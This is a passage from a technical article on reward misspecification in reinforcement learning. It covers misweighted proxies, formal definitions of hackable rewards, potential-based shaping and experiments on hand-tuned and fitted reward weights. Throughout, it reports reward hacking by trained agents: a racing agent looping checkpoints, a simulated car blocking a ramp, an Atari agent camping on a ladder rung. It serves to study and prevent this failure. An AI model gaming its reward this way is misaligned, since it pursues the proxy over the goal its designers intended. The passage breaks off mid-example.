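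The regret is at most the sum, over the features, of the error in each weight times the difference in that feature. For the robot with a training penalty of 0.99, this limit is 0.71 × 3 = 2.13, and the actual regret is 2.1. If the true penalty were 1.01 instead of 1.7, the same training penalty would give a regret of only 0.03. Crossing a threshold therefore causes a large regret only if the error in the training weight is already large. With a true penalty of 1.7, an error of 0.69 doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but a further 0.02 does, and the resulting regret reflects the whole error of 0.71.

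Small errors in the weights can still do serious harm if policies differ enormously in some feature. A bonus of 0.01 per step totals 100 over 10,000 steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) attributes many failures to people misjudging how small rewards add up. Its example is a racing agent that loops through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race.

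### Proxies that can never mislead

The thresholds concern only which policy is best. A stricter requirement is that no improvement under the proxy, at any stage of training, should lower the expected return under the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this requirement. It defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that one policy has the higher expected return under the proxy and the other has the higher expected return under the true reward, and as unhackable otherwise. A tie under one of the reward functions doesn't count as a reversal.

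Their main theorem is that an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. It applies to any set of policies that includes all small changes to the action probabilities of some policy, and so to the set of all policies. It still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered.

For a linear reward, two weight vectors w and v are hackable unless one is a positive multiple of the other, provided that policies can vary every feature independently. If w and v point in different directions, some change in the feature totals Φ raises v·Φ and lowers w·Φ. Training can make that change if it starts from a policy whose feature totals can move a little in every direction.

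The robot example shows how strict this condition is. Suppose the true penalty is 1.7, the training penalty is 1.6, and the robot can choose its behaviour at random each shift.

| Policy | Return at 1.7 (true) | Return at 1.6 (proxy) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast in every shift | 3.20 | 3.60 |
| Careful in 64% of shifts, otherwise stationary | 3.39 | 3.46 |

Switching from the mixed policy to the fast one raises the proxy return by 0.14 and lowers the true return by 0.19, so the two weight vectors are hackable. But the best policy under both vectors is to work carefully in every shift, so training that reaches this policy has no regret.

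If the robot can't randomise and has only its three behaviours, more proxies are safe. Any penalty from 1 to 2.5 is unhackable with respect to 1.7. At 1, fast and careful tie, and at 2.5, fast and stationary tie. Between 2.5 and 7, careful remains best, but the proxy ranks stationary above fast, so it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues stated that every finite set of policies has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies' visit counts, which record how often they take each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two non-constant rewards rank the policies either identically or in opposite orders.

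The 2022 paper includes an example of pure misweighting, in which a cleaning robot's proxy reward is 1 point for each of three rooms. If the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although those two rooms are worth only 2.5 together. In both versions the best policy is to clean all three rooms, so the wrong ranking would matter only if training stopped early or the robot couldn't clean everything.

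Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because nobody can predict the path that training takes through the space of policies. They concede that it is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers an alternative based on a reference policy. According to the summary in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy encounters, and hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, a training penalty of 1.6 causes no hacking if the robot ends up working carefully.

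Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a harmful reversal occurs. They generated small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and drew pairs of random rewards. One reward in each pair served as the true reward, and the proxies were blends of the two in varying proportions. As they optimised each proxy more strongly, the true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain that the policy jumps to a different corner of the set of possible behaviours once the angle between the true reward and the proxy passes a critical value, which matches the thresholds above. However, the percentage applies to blends of random rewards, and designers' errors may be more or less harmful.

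### Nine proxies in four environments

Pan and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests with larger environments, using four of them. In the first, the agent controls a few of the cars in simulated motorway traffic with an entry ramp or a bottleneck. In the second, the agent tightens or loosens social distancing during a simulated pandemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas. The third is the Atari game Riverraid. In the fourth, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine proxies by hand for these environments.

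| Environment | Error | Proxy | Misaligned | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong feature | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Narrow scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Misweighting | Health cost too small | No | No |
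| Pandemic | Wrong feature | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Wrong feature | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Wrong feature | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

They trained agents on each proxy and scored them by the true reward. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, with larger networks standing in for more capable agents. "Misaligned" means the true reward dropped, and a "sudden shift" is a point at which larger networks change to a different kind of behaviour.

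The clearest shift came on the entry ramp with average speed as the proxy. Small networks let the controlled car merge, which briefly slowed the other cars. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never arrived. Across 30 runs per policy, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases where the true reward fell, so a high correlation between them did not prevent the problem.

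Only one of the four misweighted proxies led to misalignment, compared with four of the five others. That fits the threshold account, in which a wrong weight often leaves the best policy unchanged. But the evidence is thin. If the five cases of misalignment were assigned at random among the nine proxies, the misweighted group would get at most one about one time in six. The grouping is also debatable, because the pandemic proxy that ignores political cost could count as misweighted, with a weight of zero. The comparison would then be two of five against three of four.

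Each misweighted proxy also uses only one wrong value for a weight. The best policy may change only when the error passes a threshold, so a "no" in the table doesn't mean that a larger error in the same weight would be harmless.

Whether the larger networks did worse in the glucose experiment depends on whose goals define the true reward. The proxy measures the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and larger networks reduced that risk by giving more insulin. Pan and colleagues based the true reward on the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger networks did worse on that measure, but a patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer their treatment.

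In the misweighted Riverraid case, the true reward favours staying alive as long as possible while moving smoothly, and the proxy penalises jerky movement too lightly. The table marks this proxy as not misaligned. But when the team varied the length of training, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. This is probably because an agent early in training can learn to survive longer without moving less smoothly, whereas a better-trained agent can only survive longer by moving more jerkily. Whether a proxy with a wrong weight is judged misaligned can therefore depend on how capability is varied.

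Other data in the same paper suggest that the table understates the harm. To build a test for detectors of bad policies, one of the paper's three authors labelled individual policies as acceptable or problematic. For the two misweighted traffic proxies, this author labelled 7 of 10 and 9 of 12 policies problematic, although the table marks one of these proxies as not misaligned. The labels show that results varied a lot between policies. They don't give a failure rate, because they compare each policy's true reward with that of the others and the set leaves out ambiguous policies.

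No one seems to have published a repeat of the nine-proxy comparison with stronger agents. Later work has mostly used these environments to test remedies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated preferences to correct the proxies, and Liu and colleagues trained policies to do well under the worst reward consistent with the proxy. In the versions Liu's team used, the traffic, pandemic and glucose proxies differ from the true rewards in their features, not their weights, so their results have little bearing on misweighting.

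The claim that stronger agents do more damage with a wrong reward therefore rests on other evidence. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) organise existing findings around the hypothesis that stronger optimisation drives language models towards answers where the proxy and the real goal diverge. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue mathematically that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the reward carries an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and an agent of limited ability can be useful. They also note that most recorded cases of reward hacking have been benign.

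### A small reward for a means to an end

In an earlier paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the same three researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) found that one kind of misweighting does severe damage even when it looks slight. They studied rewards that give some credit for an instrumental goal, which is worth reaching only because it leads to something else.

Their example has three states. In the common state, where the reward is 0, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental state, where the reward is −1, and can either stay or move on to the goal, where the reward is M. From the goal it returns to the common state. If each state has a feature that equals 1 when the agent is in that state, the three rewards are the weights on those features.

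Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. Suppose the training reward gives +1 in the instrumental state instead of −1, and is otherwise correct.

| Policy | True reward per step | Training reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going round | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

The best policy under the training reward stays in the instrumental state forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. This policy becomes optimal when the instrumental reward exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here. At 0.98, the right policy would still be optimal.

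The credit is only 1% of the reward for the goal, but the agent can collect it at every step and can reach the goal only about once every 102 steps. The weight error is 2, and the two policies differ by 0.99 in the share of time they spend in the instrumental state. By the limit given earlier in this section, the regret per step can therefore be at most 1.98, and it is actually 1.97. The weight error is small compared with M, but large compared with the 0.97 per step that the best policy earns.

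Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for these three states. They define the value V of a state as the total future reward expected from it under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. The training reward mixes the true reward with this value:

training reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × V.

The best policy under the mixture stays in the instrumental state, however small β is, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a β of about 2% is enough, because the instrumental state is one step from the goal and its value is nearly as high as the goal's.

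Adding a guiding term for progress can cause this mixture, and so can fitting weights to preferences. Suppose people compare short clips by each clip's rewards plus the value of its last state. The standard preference loss assumes that they judge only by the rewards. If the comparisons are between single steps from the same state, and together they link all the states, the fitted reward equals V plus a constant, even with unlimited data. This corresponds to β = 1, and in the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the fitted reward then produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

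The example needs two conditions. The states with high reward must be hard to revisit, because otherwise the agent would do better by returning to the goal. There must also be a state with high value and below-average reward that the agent can occupy repeatedly, so that it can keep collecting the misplaced credit. Marklund and colleagues expect many realistic environments to meet both conditions, but they prove the result only for their three-state example and leave a general theorem to later work.

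The best real example is a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave credit for being near the top of the ladder, and the agent could keep collecting it for as long as it remained there. It could collect the reward for completing the level only once, because that ended the game. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

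## When weights help or hinder learning

The agent on the ladder had found the behaviour that its reward function scored highest. Training can also fail when the reward function is right, because the learning algorithm never finds the best policy. Weights therefore determine which policy is optimal and also affect whether a given algorithm reaches that policy in the training time available. For example, multiplying every weight by 100 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it makes every error the algorithm learns from 100 times larger, which can make neural network training unstable.

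A reward can describe the task perfectly and still be hard to learn from. Suppose an agent gets 1 for arriving at its destination and 0 for everything else. If it starts out moving at random, it may never arrive, so it never receives a reward to learn from. Designers therefore add guiding terms, such as a small reward for each step towards the destination. These terms also have weights, and a guiding term in the wrong form can change the optimal policy.

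### Guiding terms and potentials

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a small example in which a bicycle moves along a row of four positions. Each move forwards or backwards gives a reward of −1, and the final move from the fourth position to the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every forward move.

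| Route | Original return | With the forward bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One forward-and-back detour first | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten such detours first | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the bonus, each detour adds 1 to the return, so the bicycle gets the highest return by going back and forth for as long as it can. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

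The last column shows the repair. The designer gives each position a potential, here 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. A forward move still adds 3, but a backward move now subtracts 3. Every route to the goal then totals exactly 9 more than under the original reward, so their ranking doesn't change.

The general formula for a potential-based term, when the agent moves from state s to state s′, is

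F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a trajectory of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted sum reduces to γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does in between. The term adds the same constant to the return of every policy from a given start, so it can't change their ranking.

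Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping terms preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this guarantee assumes the potential stays fixed during training, while many current methods revise their guidance as the agent learns.

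Doubling the weight on a potential-based term, or even reversing its sign, doesn't change the optimal policy, whereas changing the weights on collisions or deliveries can. The term adds the same amount to the return of every complete trajectory from a given start, so it cancels in the preference loss when people compare two such trajectories. These comparisons therefore can't determine its weight, and the designer has to choose it by how well training goes.

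### A correct optimum that the agent can't find

Preserving the optimal policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it. Many algorithms, including Q-learning, store Q-values, which are running estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential-based term to the reward has the same effect on Q-learning as leaving the reward alone and adding Φ to the initial Q-values.

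Wiewiora notes that if the initial Q-values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, high initial values keep that growth polynomial, because untried actions still look promising and the agent keeps exploring.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with the ideal potential, the true value of each state under the optimal policy. With this potential, the best action always earns exactly zero and every other action earns less. Their agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at −1, whichever action the agent tried first looked better than the rest, so it tended to repeat poor choices. When they started at 1, every action turned out worse than its initial estimate,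 so the agent had to keep retrying all of them. Neither agent learned the route within 100,000 steps, but one whose Q-values started at 0.01 learned it quickly.

Adding a constant to the potential in every state that doesn't end an episode can correct such a mismatch. In a second grid experiment, with a reward of 1 at the goal, Müller and Kudenko tried several constants for each starting Q-value. Only the constant that matched the starting value led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only two of the constants they tried produced agents that reliably solved the task.

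In practice, the guarantee can fail at the ends of episodes. Training software usually stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, and Φ has to be zero at that cutoff too. In the version of the grid task with a penalty for every step, the matching constant gave the agent a large reward for ending an episode anywhere. Some runs learned the route very quickly, and others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

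Potential-based terms have a more modest advantage in robotics. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) taught a simulated humanoid to run, using three common reward terms to encourage an upright body, a set body height and regular joint positions. They compared direct bonuses for good posture with potential-based rewards for improving it. The potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, but the results depended much less on their scale, which made them easier to tune.

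Jeon and colleagues also gave up the exact guarantee. Training was unstable with γ inside the guiding terms, so they set it to 1 there. The agent's own discount factor was 0.99, so each altered term equals a true potential-based term plus a direct bonus of 1% of the new state's potential. This bonus can still affect which policy is best, but much less than a full bonus would.

### The Hungry Thirsty experiments

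Most designers use direct bonuses and tune them by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function that way. They then tested whether a reward tuned for one algorithm still works with another.

The test environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

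A reward function here is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither].

Each number is the weight on a feature that equals 1 in that condition and 0 otherwise. The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues took each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the combinations that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes and ranked the reward functions by the task metric summed over all of training. Then they changed one setting, trained again and compared the rankings.

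Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.12 means that the two rankings put 56% of all pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
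| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

The learning rate sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates. It doesn't affect which policy is optimal, so the 0.11 in that row reflects only learning. The discount factor is harder to interpret, because changing it can also change the optimal policy. With a discount factor of 0.5, a meal nine steps away counts for only 0.2% of its full value.

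Training the neural-network algorithms took longer, so the team compared them on only 107 reward functions. Participants in a separate study had written these functions, and each function had the right optimal policy in the easier layouts of the grid. PPO and A2C adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, which may be why their results agreed most closely. Both also did best with the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], which contains no guiding terms.

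The most striking case is the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], which scored 232,055 over 5,000 training episodes with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and 107 with A2C. That is about 46 fed steps per episode with DDQN and roughly one every 47 episodes with A2C. Booth and colleagues picked this case because its gap was so large, and such gaps usually shrink on repetition. In 30 further runs of each algorithm, the intervals they report centre on about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, still more than a ninefold gap.

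Random differences between training runs also push the correlation (tau) towards zero, even if two settings favour the same reward functions. The main results don't check for this by reporting tau between two batches of runs with identical settings. The low figures are therefore good evidence that rankings from ten runs don't carry over to other settings, but they probably overstate how much the underlying rankings differ.

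### What thirty experts wrote

In the same paper, 30 people had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. They were 17 doctoral students, five master's students, seven advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Having passed a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an "expert". The available algorithms could all learn from the plain task metric, but 97% of participants added guiding terms.

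Booth and colleagues first checked whether each submitted reward function was valid, meaning that its optimal policy did as well on the task metric as the best possible policy. They computed the optimal policies directly, so failures of learning could not affect the results. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible.

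They then looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. They trained agents again on all of these participants' reward functions, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward function beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 (four extra fed steps per episode) with at least one of the algorithms.

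This is a rough test of overfitting. A participant had to beat all of their own earlier attempts on three algorithms, with ten runs each, so some would fail by chance alone. The test also left out the algorithm settings participants had chosen, so it doesn't show that the submitted reward worked better with those settings.

One participant discarded the weights [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, and submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. Dividing the second set of weights by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first, so the two differ mostly in scale. Scale is the more likely reason for the lower score, but the proportions also differ a little, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

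### One invalid reward, worked through

Another participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst is better than avoiding hunger. The participant therefore set the rewards to −1.0 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1.0 for being neither. Booth and colleagues found that the optimal policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the rewards seem to rank the individual states sensibly.

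Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the smaller grid, and drinking at every step prevents thirst. An agent that never leaves the water is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. Now suppose it leaves the water and reaches the food before it gets thirsty.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry only | 9 | 2.7 |
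| Eat until thirst returns (average) | 9 | 9.0 |
| Last meal, now thirsty | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9.0 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

In the same 29 steps at the water, the agent would earn 8.7. Most trips also go worse than this one, because in 61% of them the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food and has to turn back without eating. Over all trips, the feeding policy averages −0.08 per step, far below the 0.3 from staying at the water. If food and water are only three steps apart, the same calculation gives 0.32 per step for feeding, which is nearly the same as staying.

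Setting the 0.3 to zero wouldn't be enough to fix the reward, because the penalty of 1 for being hungry and thirsty is also too large. The agent incurs it on every step of the walk back. With food and water nine steps apart, the feeding policy would then average −0.20 per step, while drinking would earn 0. The distance between food and water determines which policy this misweighted reward favors.

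According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants set their reward values by judging how good each state was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward function twice, once to specify the task and once as a tunable setting that helps the algorithm learn.

These results all come from Hungry Thirsty, a simple environment with four weights and an agreed task metric. Invalid rewards are also easy to write for it, because the agent has to spend many steps in an unpleasant state to reach a good one. The percentages may not apply elsewhere. A later experiment also tested hand-tuned weights in the Lunar Lander simulation.

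### Weight sweeps in simulated arm movement

Experiments on a simulated human arm found weights far more forgiving. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies to control an arm with 26 muscles. One policy can take 12 to 72 hours to train, so few designers could run such a sweep for themselves. Their reward has three terms:

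r = w_bonus × (task completed) − w_distance × distance − w_effort × effort.

Distance is a function of how far the fingertip is from its target, and effort is one of four measures of physical exertion. In the main task, the arm has four coloured buttons in front of it and must press the one that matches the colour on a display.

The team first tried removing terms from the reward, and success was below 25% when they removed either the completion bonus or the distance term. The two failures probably have different causes. With only the bonus, pressing the right button is still optimal, but the arm seldom pressed any button except the green one, which suggests that it rarely earned the bonus for the others by chance. With only the distance term, the finger went to the right button but touched it from the side. That reward doesn't require a press, so longer training probably wouldn't have helped.

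The next experiment varied one weight at a time, starting from a distance weight of 1, an effort weight of 1 and a bonus of 8.

| Term | Weights tested | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0 to 100 | 0.5 to 100 | At 0.25 or less, the finger approached but usually didn't press |
| Distance | 0.1 to 10 | The whole range, if there was no effort term | Low weights combined with some effort terms |
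| Effort | 0.05 to 20 | Up to about 1 for most measures | Above 10, three of the four measures prevented success |

Without an effort term, every bonus from 0.5 to 100 led to 100% success, but the size of the bonus affected how quickly training converged. It took 12 million steps with a bonus of 8, 17 million with 50 and 24 million with 100.

The main interaction was between effort and distance. When the penalty was on joint acceleration, a distance weight of 0.2 or less could leave the arm stretched out, short of the button. With a penalty on changes in joint torque, even a distance weight of 1 could fail. Raising the effort weight too far produced similar failures, so the balance between reaching and resting may be what matters. Selder and colleagues did not test whether the failed policies were optimal for those weights, so in some cases training may have failed to find the best policy.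 The simplest measure of effort, which penalises only the signals to the muscles, worked across the widest range of weights.

The right size for the bonus also depended on how often the arm could receive it. In a second task, the fingertip had to follow a moving target and received the bonus at every step it was inside the target. Weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well in this task, but a weight of 8 was worse than no bonus. Selder and colleagues suspect that the repeated bonus added up until it outweighed the distance term.

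Designers are advised to start with a distance term and a bonus, and to add an effort term only if the movement is unstable. With a reward built this way, the arm learned to type with at most 10% of characters wrong after two million training steps. Earlier work needed five million steps and a two-stage training programme.

These results don't contradict those from Hungry Thirsty, because Selder and colleagues kept the sign of every term fixed and measured success at the end of training, while Booth and colleagues also varied the signs and counted performance throughout training. The arm study used only one learning algorithm, so it can't show whether the same ranges would hold with another. The team also trained policies without a distance term only once per setting, and tested each policy on just five episodes.

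### A weighted sum against a strict order

Sometimes the designer doesn't want to trade one goal against another. A delivery robot may prefer to stay off lawns, but it should never avoid one by taking a route over a kerb it can't climb. A lexicographic order expresses this by pursuing the second goal only when doing so doesn't make the first one worse. A weighted sum can imitate such an order only if any loss on the first goal outweighs the largest possible gain on the second. The weight this requires varies from trip to trip, because long routes can cross much more lawn than short ones.

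Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, compared the two approaches using already trained policies that propose a path. They nudged each path towards lower costs while the robot was running. Their weights therefore affect the steering and not the learning, but each nudge has a step size, which acts much like a learning rate.

Let g be the cost with priority, such as hitting an obstacle, and f the preference. The weighted sum moves the path against the gradient ∇f + w∇g. The lexicographic method replaces the fixed weight w with a multiplier λ that it recalculates at every nudge:

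λ = max(0, (φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|²).

φ is the required rate of decrease in g. Suppose the path can vary in only one dimension, with ∇f = −3, ∇g = 2 and φ = 1. Then λ = (1 + 6)/4 = 1.75, and g falls at exactly the required rate of 1. A fixed weight of 1 would let g rise at a rate of 2, while a weight of 10 would make it fall at a rate of 34 and overwhelm the preference. If ∇f were 1, following the preference would already reduce g fast enough, so λ would be zero.

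In one test, a robot arm moved a rod between six obstacles along a requested route. With the fixed weight, the success rate was 35% at a weight of 0.001, 100% at 1, and 90% at 10, 100 and 1,000. At the high weights, the arm largely ignored the requested route. The lexicographic method has a setting for how strongly it enforces a decrease in g, and every value from 0.1 to 1,000 gave 100% success.

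The best fixed weight also changed with the step size.

| Method | Success at step size 8 | At 16 | At 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.1 | 95.6% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | 100% | 93.3% | 55.6% |
| Weighted sum, w = 10 | 89.4% | 77.2% | 52.8% |
| Lexicographic | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

A designer who had tuned the weight at a step size of 8 would have chosen a weight of 1. At a step size of 32, that weight does almost 18 percentage points worse than a weight of 0.1. The lexicographic method used the same setting throughout.

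A well-chosen weight could still match the lexicographic method. On a set of household manipulation tasks, where costs stay within a similar range from one episode to the next, the tuned weighted sum succeeded 78% of the time and the lexicographic method 81%. Jia and How don't claim a real difference between the two.

The gap was wider for a simulated delivery robot on 60 routes of very different lengths. With the lexicographic method, the robot completed 56 routes on average and drove 2.6 metres on grass per route. With the three best weighted sums from a small search, it completed 50 or 51 and drove 6.3 to 6.8 metres on grass. Keeping to the strict order increased the average route length from about 28 metres to 37.

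## Why a good fit can still give a poor policy

Designers set most of the weights in these experiments by hand, but fitted weights can fail too, even when they predict people's judgments accurately. One cause is that the fit is reliable only for the kinds of behaviour that people compared, and training may push the policy towards other kinds. Another is the assumption that people judge a short clip only by the rewards within it. If they also think about what will happen next, the fitted weights may describe something other than the goal.

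### A feature that never varies

Suppose the delivery robot can take short cuts across flower beds, and the reward has a third feature that counts the beds it crosses. In every shift that people compared, the robot kept to the path. The third entry of every feature difference is then zero, so the weight on flower beds has no effect on the preference loss, and a small penalty on large weights sets that weight to zero.

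The other two weights are still about 0.413 for a delivery and −0.696 for a bump. Suppose people would subtract 0.5 for each bed if asked. Training now produces a policy that does the work in a new way.

| Behaviour | Deliveries | Bumps | Beds crossed | Fitted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Short cuts | 14 | 1 | 20 | 5.09 | −4.91 |

The robot tramples 20 flower beds per shift, for a regret of 7.1. Held-out judgments from the same kinds of shift as the training comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem. Adding a few comparisons that involve flower beds would fix it, but adding a million more without them wouldn't.

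The rank check in the fitting procedure catches this case, but not a feature that varies in only one comparison out of ten thousand, because that one comparison can be enough to give the feature differences full rank.

### An error bound weighted by the data

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses what happens when the data cover some features much better than others. The agent sees a state s, such as a question, and takes one action a, such as an answer. The reward is w·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the features of the action in that state. The analysis assumes that the designer knows the features and keeps them fixed, that features and weights have limited size, and that judgments follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the true weights add up to zero, which is meant to make them identifiable.

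As before, xᵢ is the difference in features between the two options in comparison i. With N comparisons, let

M = (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + x_N x_Nᵀ)/N.

This matrix measures coverage. For any direction v in the space of weights, vᵀMv is the average of (v·xᵢ)². It is large if the compared options often differ along v, and zero if they never do. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

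√[(ŵ − w*)ᵀ(M + λI)(ŵ − w*)] ≤ C √[(n + ln(1/δ))/(κ²N) + λB²].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ŵ, w* | The fitted weights and the true weights |
| n, N | The number of weights and the number of comparisons |
| δ | The accepted chance that the bound fails |
| C | A constant that is the same for every problem |
| K, B | The greatest possible length of a feature list φ and of a weight vector |
| κ | The smallest possible value of p(1 − p), which is 1/(2 + exp(2KB) + exp(−2KB)) |
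| λ, I | A small positive number and the identity matrix, which together make M + λI invertible |

The lemma's formula for κ has KB where the proof uses 2KB, the largest possible difference between two rewards. κ shrinks quickly as that difference grows, because near-certain judgments carry little information.

If λ is negligible, the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs that people compared. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit on this error. The theorem therefore guarantees good predictions on pairs like those in the data, but the error can still be large in any direction along which those pairs rarely differ.

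### Four actions and one unlucky answer

Zhu and colleagues show with a small example that this can ruin the policy. The example has one state and four actions, and the true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. The third feature is zero for every action, so only the first two weights affect the reward. People compare a₁ with a₂ in all but one of the N comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one.

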